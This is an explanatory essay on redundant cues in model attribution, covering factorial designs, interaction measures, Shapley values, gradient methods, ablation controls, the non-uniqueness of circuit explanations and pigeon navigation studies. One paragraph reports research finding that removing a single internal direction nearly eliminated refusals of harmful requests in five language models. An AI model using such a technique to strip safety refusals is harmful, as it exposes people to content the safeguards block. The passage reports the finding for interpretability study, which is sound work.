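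Two cues in a model can easily be related in the way Jane and Julie are. Suppose a classifier has the logit −6 + 8S + 4W, where S is a strong cue and W a weak one. With both present, the logit is 6 and the label is "yes". Removing the weak cue lowers the logit to 2, which leaves the label unchanged, while removing the strong cue lowers it to −2, which flips the label. If both cues can only be present or absent, removing the weak cue never changes the label, and the weak cue belongs to no minimal removal set. But if the strong cue can also appear at half strength, the logit there is 2 with the weak cue and −2 without it, so removing the weak cue does flip the label. Whether the model's label relies on the weak cue therefore depends on which settings of the strong cue we consider relevant, just as Jane's status depends on what Julie could have done.

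### The cause of one output and reliance in general

All of these theories are about actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. "David's smoking caused his cancer last year" is a claim of this kind, whereas "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. Claims that a model relies on a feature are also general, because they concern what the model would do across a range of settings.

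When the only variables are cues and an output, we can infer that a model relies on a cue if the cue is an actual cause of the output. If a cue belongs to a minimal removal set, removing the rest of the set doesn't change the output, but removing the cue as well does. The cue therefore makes a difference in at least one setting, and the model relies on it if that setting is relevant. We can't infer the reverse, that a cue the model relies on is an actual cause of a given output. In a 6–5 election, the result depends in general on all eleven votes, but the five votes for the loser didn't cause the winner's victory. Likewise, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw whenever Suzy doesn't throw, but his throw didn't break the bottle when her rock arrived first.

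The distinction matters in practice for the bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. The bank would accept Alice only if both her gender and her bad credit were changed, so from the outside the two look like simultaneous rocks. Adding a variable for whether the bank rejected her over her credit makes the case one of preemption. The bank did not reject her over her credit, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that Alice is a man, the bank accepts her. Her gender therefore caused the rejection, and her credit did not. An auditor can find out whether the bank ever uses credit by changing both facts about applicants, but to tell Alice why the bank rejected her, the auditor also needs to know that it never looked at her credit.

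## Designs that edit several cues at once

An auditor who changes both an applicant's gender and credit record can find an effect that neither change shows alone. The standard plan for such tests is the full factorial design, in which the experimenter tries every combination of the factors. If each cue is either present or absent, two cues give four combinations and three give eight.

Suppose a language model reads a short document and has to name the country where Ana was born. Sentence A is "Ana was born in Portugal." Sentence B is "Ana was born in Velmora," and sentence C is "Velmora is a village in Portugal." Velmora is invented, so the model can't infer the country from B without C. The model answers "Portugal" if it has A, or if it has both B and C.

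| Sentences in the document | Answer is "Portugal" |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes |
| A, B | yes |
| A, C | yes |
| B, C | yes |
| A | yes |
| B | no |
| C | no |
| none | no |

The original document contains all three sentences, and a tester who runs the other seven versions has completed the design.

Factorial designs come from agricultural experiments. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1926) made a first attempt at principles for comparing treatments on plots of land, and rejected the common advice to study one question at a time. He thought experimenters sometimes can't learn the effect of one factor without also varying another. Varying several factors together also takes fewer runs than testing each separately, because every run gives information about every factor. In the table above, comparing the four versions with A to the four without it measures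 the effect of A, and the same eight versions can be regrouped to measure the effects of B and C.

The design also does what several theories of causation require. For the chosen cues, the tester makes each of the hypothetical changes that we only imagine when applying the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions. The design also covers every setting in the definition of reliance, so if changing a cue makes no difference in any of the eight versions, the tester can conclude that the model doesn't rely on it in those settings.

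Testing each cue only as present or absent may not be enough, however. Showing that the private obeys the general over the major also requires runs in which their orders conflict. If each officer can order a charge, order a retreat or stay silent, there are nine runs instead of four, and the orders conflict in two of them.

### Measuring how two cues combine

Let f(11) be the output with both cues present, f(10) the output with only the first, f(01) the output with only the second, and f(00) the output with neither. The interaction between the cues is

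f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00).

This is the effect of adding one cue when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent.

| Rule | f(11) | f(10) | f(01) | f(00) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A plus B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF found a large positive interaction by accident. They wanted to test a cheaper part, and a statistician showed them how to also vary the heat treatment and ring shape in the same eight runs. The cheaper part made little difference. But the relative life of the bearings was 18 with the standard heat treatment and ring shape, 21 with only the new heat treatment, 23 with only the new ring shape, and 106 with both. The interaction is 106 − 23 − 21 + 18 = 80. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without noticing this interaction,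 probably because they usually changed one thing at a time.

When two cues each raise the output, a negative interaction suggests redundancy, because the second cue adds less once the first is present. When they lower the output, redundancy can produce a positive interaction instead. For example, if either cue is enough to stop a model from answering "yes", then f(00) is 1 and the other three values are 0, so the interaction is +1. Testers can avoid misreading the sign by looking at all four values, or by measuring the output that the cues make more likely.

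The interaction also depends on the scale. For the earlier model with the logit −3 + 6A + 6B, the interaction on the probability scale is 0.9999 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.047, or about −0.86, close to the value for a pure OR. On the logit scale, it is 9 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, because each cue adds six whether or not the other is present.

If the logit can't rise above 3, the interaction is about −0.91 on the probability scale and −6 on the logit scale. A tester who records only probabilities will see almost no difference between the model that keeps adding up the evidence and the one that stops after the first cue, but the difference is clear in the logits.

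### Removal tests and insertion tests

Few testers run every combination of cues. Most use a removal or an insertion test and change one cue at a time. In a removal test, they start with every cue present and see whether the output is lost as they take cues away. In an insertion test, they start with the cues absent and see whether adding them makes the output appear.

Removing one cue at a time reveals both parts of an AND and neither part of an OR. Inserting one cue at a time into an empty input does the reverse, because either cue alone is enough under OR and does nothing under AND. Heimersheim and Nanda call removal "noising" and insertion "denoising" when the edits are to activity inside a network, and they stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Removal tests what is necessary to maintain the output, and insertion tests what is sufficient to restore it.

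Software for these experiments often defaults to one test. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers by how desirable they are. It offers both tests, labels one "necessity" and the other "sufficiency", and uses noising by default. Users who keep the default will tend to miss components that back each other up.

Running both the removal and insertion tests can distinguish the rules. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both tests to classify the connections inside a network. They class a connection as part of an AND if only removal finds it, part of an OR if only insertion finds it, and part of a sum if both do. The two tests need matching thresholds, because an insertion test that is too strict can miss a connection that belongs to a sum, which will then look like part of an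 AND.

The question about Ana is harder because its rule puts an AND inside an OR. Removing any one sentence from the full document leaves the answer at "Portugal". Adding one sentence to an empty document produces the answer only if the sentence is A. A tester who ran both tests would therefore find A and dismiss B and C, although B and C together are enough to produce the answer. Chen and colleagues analyze one junction at a time and assume that it feeds the output directly. If B and C met at their own junction in a network, a tester with access to that junction could study the AND separately, but a tester who saw only the input and the answer could not.

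### Minimal removal sets

A tester has to remove at least two sentences to change the answer about Ana. Removing A and either B or C works, but removing only B and C doesn't, because A still states the answer. The minimal removal sets are therefore {A, B} and {A, C}, and every sentence belongs to at least one of them.

We can also list the smallest sets of cues that produce the answer when added to an empty document, which here are {A} and {B, C}. A removal set must include at least one cue from each of these sets, so it must contain A and at least one of B and C. The same relation holds for any model in which adding a cue never undoes the output, so a tester with a complete list of one kind of set can work out the other list without running the model again.

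Pairwise interactions are less stable because they can depend on whether a third cue is present. When C is present, the interaction between A and B is −1, because either A or B is then enough to produce the output. When C is absent, B has no effect and the interaction is 0. B and C have an interaction of +1 when A is absent and 0 when A is present, so a tester who starts from the full document would conclude that B and C do not interact. The change in a pair's interaction when a third cue is added is called a three-way interaction, and here it is −1.

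### Shapley values

Testers often want one number for each cue, and many use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the cues to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and crediting each cue with the change in output when it arrives. The cue's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give the standard formula. For a cue i among n cues, it is the sum, over every set S of the other cues, of

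|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i added) − f(S)].

Here |S| is the number of cues in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those cues come before i.

The three sentences about Ana can be added in six orders. In ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB, the answer appears when A is added. In BCA it appears when C is added, and in CBA when B is added. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

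All three sentences score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, because each becomes decisive once one other sentence is removed. Responsibility depends on the fewest changes needed to make a cue decisive, whereas the Shapley value also reflects how many settings make it decisive. Sentence A is decisive in three of the four settings of B and C, while sentence B is decisive only when C is present and A is absent. The Shapley values add up to the total effect of 1, but the responsibilities add up to 1.5.

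Which number is better depends on its use. Someone who has to hide the answer with as few deletions as possible should know that each sentence becomes decisive after one other deletion. The Shapley values are more informative about how often each sentence would matter in partial copies of the document. The two measures agree when k cues are exact copies and any one is enough, since each cue then scores 1/k.

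A cue can have a Shapley value of zero even if the model relies on it. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two cues is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding either cue first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Each cue's average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is therefore zero, although the output depends only on these two cues. This can't happen if adding a cue never lowers the output, because no negative contributions can then cancel the positive ones.

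Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of cues. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) study systems that fetch documents before answering a question, and they test at most ten subsets per document. That limit allows all 32 subsets of five documents, but only 100 of the 1,024 subsets of ten. They also omit one step of a standard approximation because that step assumes the documents are independent, and fetched documents often overlap.

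*Shapley Context Pruning* instead samples random orders, 50 by default for questions with about ten sentences. It scores sentences with a small network trained for the purpose, so each run takes little compute. With 50 orders, the paper's error bound guarantees with 95% probability only that all ten estimates are within about 0.49 of their true values on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the small network is perfect. Real errors are usually much smaller, but lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders. The approach still has a clear advantage over removing one sentence at a time, which gave duplicated sentences scores near zero in the paper's tests.

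### The saturation problem in gradient methods

Researchers who score inputs by gradients also encountered redundancy. By 2013, some researchers were covering parts of an image and watching the network's response, while others were calculating how sensitive the output was to each pixel. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that both methods fail on a saturated network, whose output has stopped rising because the inputs already supply enough evidence. Their example was the small network described earlier, which saturates when its two inputs add up to 1.

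DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. In the example, both inputs are 1, and both are 0 in the reference. Moving from the reference to the actual input raises the output from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT credits each input with 1/2 of this rise. An earlier method, integrated gradients, gets the same result by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Both methods can detect the redundant inputs because, like a combined edit, they take account of what happens when both inputs are weaker or missing.

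These methods can still divide credit badly. Suppose a network returns the smaller of two inputs, a continuous version of AND. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the reference is zero for both, the output is 2. The Shapley value of each input is 1, because neither can raise the output alone. But DeepLIFT's basic rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller input, because the output equals that input all along the straight line from the reference to the actual inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule to DeepLIFT that restores the even split by treating positive and negative contributions separately.

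All such scores depend on the reference. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image. For DNA, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, and they advise users to ask themselves what they want to measure differences against.

### Many copies, and the cost of testing them

If any one of k cues is enough for the output, removing fewer than k of them can't change it, because at least one always remains. Every interaction calculated from such removals is therefore zero. With three copies, for example, the third stays in place whether neither, one, the other or both of any pair are removed, so all four values in the formula are 1.

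If a tester removes each pair of cues in turn and the output never changes, that rules out an effect from removing one or two cues, but removing three or more together might still change the output. When k cues are redundant copies, inserting any one of them alone detects it in a single run. But if the output needs k cues together, inserting fewer than k never produces it.

| Cues | Single edits | Pairs | All combinations |
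|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 |

At one second per run, testing all combinations of 20 cues would take twelve days. If the tester assumes that no removal set needs more than four cues, 6,195 runs are enough. With 100 cues, the same assumption still requires about four million runs, so testers look for designs that skip most of the combinations.

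### Running a fraction of the design

Statisticians save runs with fractional factorial designs, which include only a chosen part of the full table. These designs can't separate certain effects, a problem called confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) begins with an extreme case in which a chemist makes two runs at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200° with 1.5%. Any change in yield could come from the temperature, the catalyst or both, and the same number estimates both effects. Similarly, a tester can't separate the effects of cues that always appear together.

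Good fractions confound the effects of single cues only with complicated interactions, which the experimenter then assumes are negligible. That assumption is often reasonable in industry, but not for the question about Ana. The table below gives the average effect of each sentence, defined as the share of "Portugal" answers with the sentence present minus the share with it absent.

| Versions of the document | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
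|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| the four with an even number of sentences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the four with an odd number of sentences | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each half of the design is balanced, since every sentence appears in two of its four versions. But the three sentences appear to matter equally in one half, while only A appears to matter in the other. The halves disagree because neither can separate the effect of a sentence from the interaction between the other two, and in this example those interactions are large.

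Rocke also describes a four-factor design that cannot distinguish the interaction between A and B from the one between C and D. If only A and B are redundant, this does little harm, because A and B each have an average effect of 1/2, while C and D have none. But if all four cues are copies and any one is enough, the result depends on which eight runs are used. The eight runs with an odd number of cues always include at least one, so the output never changes and no cue appears to matter. The other eight include the empty input and do show an effect.

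### Searching step by step

A greedy search removes whichever cue lowers the output most, then repeats this step on the remaining cues. It works well when each useful removal noticeably changes the output. With two redundant cues among a hundred, removing any single cue has no effect, so the search chooses arbitrarily until it happens to remove one of the pair.

Some programs find the parts of a network involved in a task by discarding every connection whose removal seems harmless. If two connections are redundant, the program discards the first because the second is still there, and then has to keep the second. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that such a search recovers only part of an OR, where either connection is enough, and that which part it recovers depends on the order in which it tests the connections. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from a gradient, without removing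 any connections, recover none of the OR.

Removing any one of the three sentences about Ana leaves the answer unchanged, so a search can instead start with all three removed. It then restores them one at a time, keeping each in the document unless the answer returns. Sentence A brings the answer back, so it is removed again. Sentence B doesn't, so it stays. Sentence C then completes the second route to the answer, so it is removed too. A and C form a minimal removal set. If C is restored before B, the set is A and B instead.

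This procedure needs about one run per cue, however many copies there are, as long as adding a cue never undoes the output. But it finds only one minimal removal set, and a cue outside that set may belong to another. Huang and colleagues' proof about relevant features implies that finding every cue that belongs to at least one such set is much harder.

### Testing cues in groups

A tester can remove half of the cues at once, rule out that half if the output stays the same, and otherwise divide it further. If one cue among 1,000 is decisive, about ten rounds of halving will find it. Laboratories sometimes save on blood tests in a similar way, by mixing many samples and clearing the whole group with one test if the mixture is negative.

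The method assumes that removing a group of cues will have an effect if the model uses any cue in the group. This assumption can fail when redundant copies fall into different groups. If a document gives the answer on pages 7 and 34, removing the first twenty pages leaves the copy on page 34, and removing the rest leaves the copy on page 7. The model can still find the answer both times, so the tester would wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on any part of the document.

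Random groups are safer than fixed ones, because copies that are in different groups in one run may be in the same group in the next. If each run removes each cue independently with probability one half, it removes all k copies with probability 1/2^k.

| Copies | Chance that one run removes them all | Runs for a 95% chance of doing so at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
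| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

Removing more cues per run helps when the cues are copies of one another. If each run keeps a tenth of the cues, ten copies are all missing about 35% of the time. But two cues that work only together, like sentences B and C, would both be present in just one run out of a hundred, so no single removal rate is good for both kinds of rule.

### Estimating a small number of interactions

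Newer methods use random or near-random removals to estimate the interactions between cues. They rely on the fact that any function of n present-or-absent cues is a weighted sum of 2^n terms, one for each set of cues. Each term is +1 if the input contains an even number of the cues in its set and −1 if it contains an odd number. The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. Finding all of them would require testing every combination of cues, but if only a few are large, a tester may need far fewer runs.

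*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) identifies which sets of cues matter in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. It chooses the removals so that the weights of many sets merge into a single sum, which is the confounding that fractional designs try to control. If large weights are rare, most sums contain at most one. Shifting the pattern of removals then flips the sign of that weight in a way that identifies its set, and an algorithm for correcting errors in noisy messages recovers the set from the signs. With 100 cues and interactions among up to five of them, the method needs about 20,000 runs, although there are about 79 million possible sets of five or fewer cues.

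SPEX predicted the effects of random removals up to 20% better than methods that score each cue separately. In a picture of a dog playing with a basketball, it found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball. Interactions between different parts of the dog were negative, meaning that their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and Kang and colleagues interpreted this as redundancy.

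The method can fail if many interactions matter. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that an important interaction among several cues usually comes with important interactions among smaller subsets of those cues. They remove random sets of cues, train a collection of small decision trees to predict the model's output, and read the interactions from the trees. They also treated training images as the cues, retrained an image classifier on different subsets of them, and found that very similar images had redundant effects.

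Butler and colleagues' evidence for the assumption comes from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. When a set of cues had one of the largest weights, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one of its cues did too. But they measured this on weights that SPEX had estimated, so the figure may not hold for models whose interactions SPEX can't recover. The trees did worse in simulations where the important interactions didn't come with smaller ones.

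Two redundant cues suit both methods. The weights for A, for B and for the pair all have size 1/4, so there are few weights, and the pair's weight comes with the weights for A and B. With ten copies, there are 1,023 weights of size 1/1,024, one for each set of one to ten copies. The smaller sets still accompany the larger ones, as ProxySPEX requires, but no small group of weights describes the rule. In 20,000 random removals, all ten copies would be missing about 20 times. In 2,000 removals, they would be missing about twice, and a tester could easily mistake two unusual outputs for noise.

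## What combined edits cannot establish

Even testing every combination of cues shows only what the model outputs for each combination. Suppose two cues, A and B, produce the OR table. One program that gives this table checks A first, outputs 1 if A is present, and checks B only if A is absent. Another checks both cues at once and outputs 1 if either is present.

When both cues are present, the first program is a case of preemption, because it produces the output from A without reading B. The second is a case of overdetermination. As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, no set of input edits can distinguish the two, because the programs give the same output for every input. A program's text can also mislead, because many programming languages evaluate "A or B" in the first way, skipping B if A is true.

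Both programs rely on both cues, so this limit doesn't affect a test for reliance alone. It does matter when someone like Alice, whose bank never looked at her credit, wants to know what produced a particular output.

Telling the programs apart requires other evidence. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give the example of a trial in which the side where the bullet entered the body can show which of two people fired the fatal shot. For the two programs, the evidence could be whether the computer ever read B, or how long it took to respond.

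### Evidence from timing and from inside the model

Suppose that each check of a cue takes either 80 or 120 milliseconds, with equal probability. The average response times are then as follows.

| Cues present | A first, then B if needed | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| both | 100 ms | 90 ms |
| only A | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| only B | 200 ms | 100 ms |

The second program is fastest when both cues are present, because it can respond as soon as the quicker check finishes. People usually show a similar gain. *Redundant-target processing is robust against changes to task load* gives the example of a driver at a railway crossing, who will probably brake sooner for a flashing light and a loud bell than for either alone. This gain doesn't prove that the driver checks both at once, because a program that checked A and B one at a time in random order would also respond faster with both present, averaging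 100 milliseconds instead of the 150 it averages with only one.

Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, used a sharper test, in which people sorted drawn faces by eye spacing and lip height. Cheng and Little made each feature easy or hard to judge and applied the interaction formula to the average response times. When people have to check both features, the result is zero if they check one after the other, because the delays add up. It is negative if they check both at once, because the delays overlap, and positive if they pool the features into a single signal. Several of these accounts predict the same accuracy, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. The response times best fitted a model in which people examined the two halves of the face one after the other on some trials and both at once on others.

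Timing is less useful for neural networks because a standard network runs the same layers for every input, so the evidence usually has to come from inside the network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks whose outputs, after a set delay, depended on the input in exactly the same way. In one network the units fed back into each other, and in the other the signal passed down a chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20:1 after about 17 trials.

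He and colleagues found such differences in language models too. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. In the middle-sized model, two attention heads (components that move information between words) were enough to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models each needed three.

### Several explanations of one network

Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still followed the rule perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork.

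They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

Some of this abundance comes from the test. Running a subnetwork alone shows only whether it is sufficient, and a network with redundant parts can contain several sufficient subnetworks, so the 85 subnetworks are not necessarily rival accounts of what the intact network does. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because their intermediate steps differ and both passed a test that changed those steps. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to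 account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out.

Larger networks do not necessarily avoid this problem. Training the small networks on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but widening their hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted subnetworks from 38 to 910,000. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that explanations remain non-unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

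In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one leading from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first step ("France") into the full question often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone, so a tester who stopped at the first such subset would have missed the other.

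However, alternative explanations aren't always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined the circuits, or subnetworks proposed as explanations, that result from different but defensible choices of analysis. These circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so further experiments could in principle distinguish them.

### Cues missing from the list

If removing both A and B doesn't change the output, the result is as ambiguous as a null result from a single edit, because a third cue that nobody listed may have kept the output the same. If the document about Ana also mentioned her Portuguese birth certificate, a tester could remove sentences A, B and C, still get the answer "Portugal", and wrongly conclude that the model ignores all three. The same could happen with no cue left in the input if Ana were famous, because the model could have learned her birthplace in training.

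An incomplete list of cues undermines some claims more than others. He and colleagues point out that one example can show that some set of at most three components can carry an answer, but showing that no smaller set can requires ruling out every smaller set. In their language models, ruling out all the single attention heads took about 1,000 interventions, and all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. They could check every head and pair because each model has a fixed number of heads, but nobody has a complete list of the cues in a photograph.

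Collecting more data can't make up for failing to record part of a network. He and colleagues also studied a measure of how far a four-unit network works as an integrated whole. The measure has a maximum of 1.21 bits. If one unit goes unrecorded, a valid 95% interval for the measure can have an expected width of at least 1.02 bits, however many trials the experimenter runs.

A tester can at least check whether the list is missing a cue by testing the model on an input without any of the listed cues and on an empty input. If the model gives the answer only for the first, it is using an unlisted cue in the input. If it gives the answer for both, it doesn't need the input.

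An insertion test largely avoids the problem of unlisted cues, because it starts from an empty input. If adding A makes the model give the answer, the model relies on A in that setting. But the test misses cues that work only in combination, and an empty input may not be a setting anyone considers relevant.

### Damage that looks like redundancy

A combined edit may change the output because it damaged the input rather than because it removed the cues. Suppose an image classifier's label stays the same when any one patch is blacked out but changes when any two are. Patches A and B will then show the OR pattern even if neither contains a cue. Random edits of the same size can distinguish the two explanations.

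| Patches blacked out | If only A and B carry the signal | If any two patches are too many |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | label changes | label changes |
| A and a random patch | label stays | label changes |
| two random patches | label stays | label changes |

A large effect means little without a comparison to removing the same number of random components. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes removing 18 layers of one type from a small language model. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to about 268,000. Removing 18 random layers raised it to about 1.75 million on average, so the first result does not show that layers of that type were especially important.

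The random edit should also resemble the real one in more than the number of parts removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested an image model using random disturbances with the same strength and position as the real ones. How the rest of the model compensated depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

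Zeroing a group of neurons can have a larger effect than zeroing random ones even if the group carries no information about the particular question. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needed. The equivalent control for a document is to replace a sentence with a similar one about something else instead of deleting it.

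Removing part of a model can impair everything it does. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying the amount removed and comparing removals of different parts that reduce general performance equally. If only one of those removals affects the behaviour being studied, general damage is unlikely to explain the effect.

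A tester can also avoid the combined edit by finding inputs that never had the backup cue. If removing A changes the output on those inputs, one small edit is enough to show that the model relies on A. But these inputs may differ in other ways. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach has sand in place of grass.

All of these comparisons assume that the edit removed the cue and spared everything else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked this for edits to the internal states of the language model BERT. One sentence leaves out the verb in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The right verb is "locks", because "boy" is singular, and the plural "keys" should make no difference. After an edit meant to switch the subject between singular and plural, they used separately trained classifiers to read from the model's internal state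 whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural.

Completeness, C, measures how closely the reading for the subject matches the intended result. Selectivity, S, measures how little the reading for the other noun changes. Both range from 0 to 1, and overall reliability is 2CS/(C + S). An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of about 0.64.

The classifiers themselves could have relied on redundant cues. If singular subjects usually appeared near other singular nouns, a classifier could infer the subject's number from the nearby noun's number, or the reverse. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on sentences in which the two numbers were independent. They found that no editing method was reliable in every layer, and that replacing a property with its opposite was much more reliable than trying to erase it. *The Cognitive Revolution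 in Interpretability* (2024) explains that later layers often still contain a property that an edit removed from an earlier one, but that a more powerful edit may do more unintended damage.

Even an edit that passes these checks can create an input or internal state unlike any that occurred in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a state harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of their examples, an edit switches a small network's output from class B to class A, as intended, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural example of A. The result would seem to confirm a wrong theory of how the network normally recognizes A. Grant and colleagues reduced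 the problem by training the editing method to keep internal states closer to natural ones, without lowering the method's accuracy, but they warn that small differences can still activate hidden pathways.

### Cues that never separate in use

Suppose a program counts cows in pictures from a camera above a pasture, and every cow in the pictures is standing on grass. Combined edits, with suitable controls, show that the program relies on both the grass and the animals' shape. People disagree about whether relying on grass matters if cows and grass always appear together.

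On one view, only a model's behaviour on inputs that actually occur matters. Méloux and colleagues discuss the related view that an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict and control the model, even if other explanations do so equally well. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but predict the same results. For Mueller, the answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to shrink or edit a model may need to know only which components directly affect its output, while someone who wants to know how it will generalize should also study some that affect the output only indirectly.

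Defenders of the first view must show that the cues will stay together in use, not just in testing. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen test images separates the cues, the true rate of such images could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that processes a million images a day would receive about 300 exceptions daily. The calculation assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images, and snow on the pasture would make this false. The assumption is much safer for a camera inside a closed factory than for a public chatbot.

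On the opposing view, hidden reliance matters because cues that appeared together in training can separate in deployment, as researchers showed with agents trained on the video game CoinRun. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar problem in biology. Researchers had simulated neural circuits that behaved alike, but they had tested each circuit in only one condition, so they couldn't tell whether the circuits would still behave alike after a disturbance. Grant and colleagues give an example in which an internal change alters a network's label in one context but not in another. They say that finding every such effect would require testing all possible contexts, which is infeasible.

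People may also change a model deliberately. Five language models tested by He and colleagues refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. When the researchers removed a single direction from the models' internal activity, none of the models refused more than 1.4% of such requests. Anyone able to modify the models could exploit this weakness, which could not be inferred from the original refusal rates.

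An artificial edit that changes the output doesn't show that hidden reliance is harmful, because inputs like the edited one may never occur. Showing harm requires a realistic case in which the cues separate and the output is wrong. One such case is enough, whereas ruling out harm requires a claim about every future input. For the cow counter, a tester could photograph cows on snow and on bare earth. If the program still counts them correctly, its reliance on grass does no harm in those conditions.

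## Experiments on animals and genes with backups

A tester who photographs cows on snow wants a setting where the backup cue is missing. Biologists studying how pigeons find their way home have used cloudy days for the same purpose.

### Pigeons with magnets

A pigeon released far from its loft can work out directions from the sun's position and the time of day. It may also sense the Earth's magnetic field. To test this, researchers attached small bar magnets to pigeons. The Earth's field is still present, but close to the bird the magnet's field is stronger and turns with the bird, which should make the combined field useless as a compass. Other pigeons carried nonmagnetic brass bars to control for the burden of wearing a bar.

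The biologist William Keeton reported in 1971 that magnets often disoriented pigeons under overcast skies. On sunny days they usually made little difference.

| Sky | Pigeons with brass bars | Pigeons with magnets |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | oriented | oriented |
| overcast | oriented | often disoriented |

These results match the OR table, with the sun and the magnetic field as the two cues. The magnet had an effect when clouds removed the backup cue, the sun. Anyone who released the birds only in good weather would have concluded that pigeons don't use the magnetic field.

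Later results were less consistent. In 1980, Walcott released pigeons at two magnetic anomalies, places where the Earth's field is irregular. A magnet did not mask the anomalies' effect on the birds, although magnets had masked the effect of natural magnetic disturbances in earlier work. It should have done so if the anomalies confused the birds through the same sense that a magnet disrupts. One possible explanation is that pigeons have one magnetic sense for direction and another for position, and that bar magnets disrupt only the first. *A magnetic pulse does not affect homing pigeon navigation* (Holland, Filannino and Gagliardo, 2013) reports that a magnetic pulse had no effect on pigeons tracked by GPS, although an earlier study had found that a pulse disrupted pigeons' orientation.

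Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues (2021), in *A magnet attached to the forehead disrupts magnetic compass orientation*, describe the whole record as inconsistent. Some studies found that magnets disrupted navigation, others found no effect, and in some the effect changed between repeats or from year to year. Studies in which the birds could see the sun or had other cues tended to find no effect, and the paper calls these results "generally inconclusive". A visible sun can explain many of the null results, but not why the same experiment sometimes gave different results.

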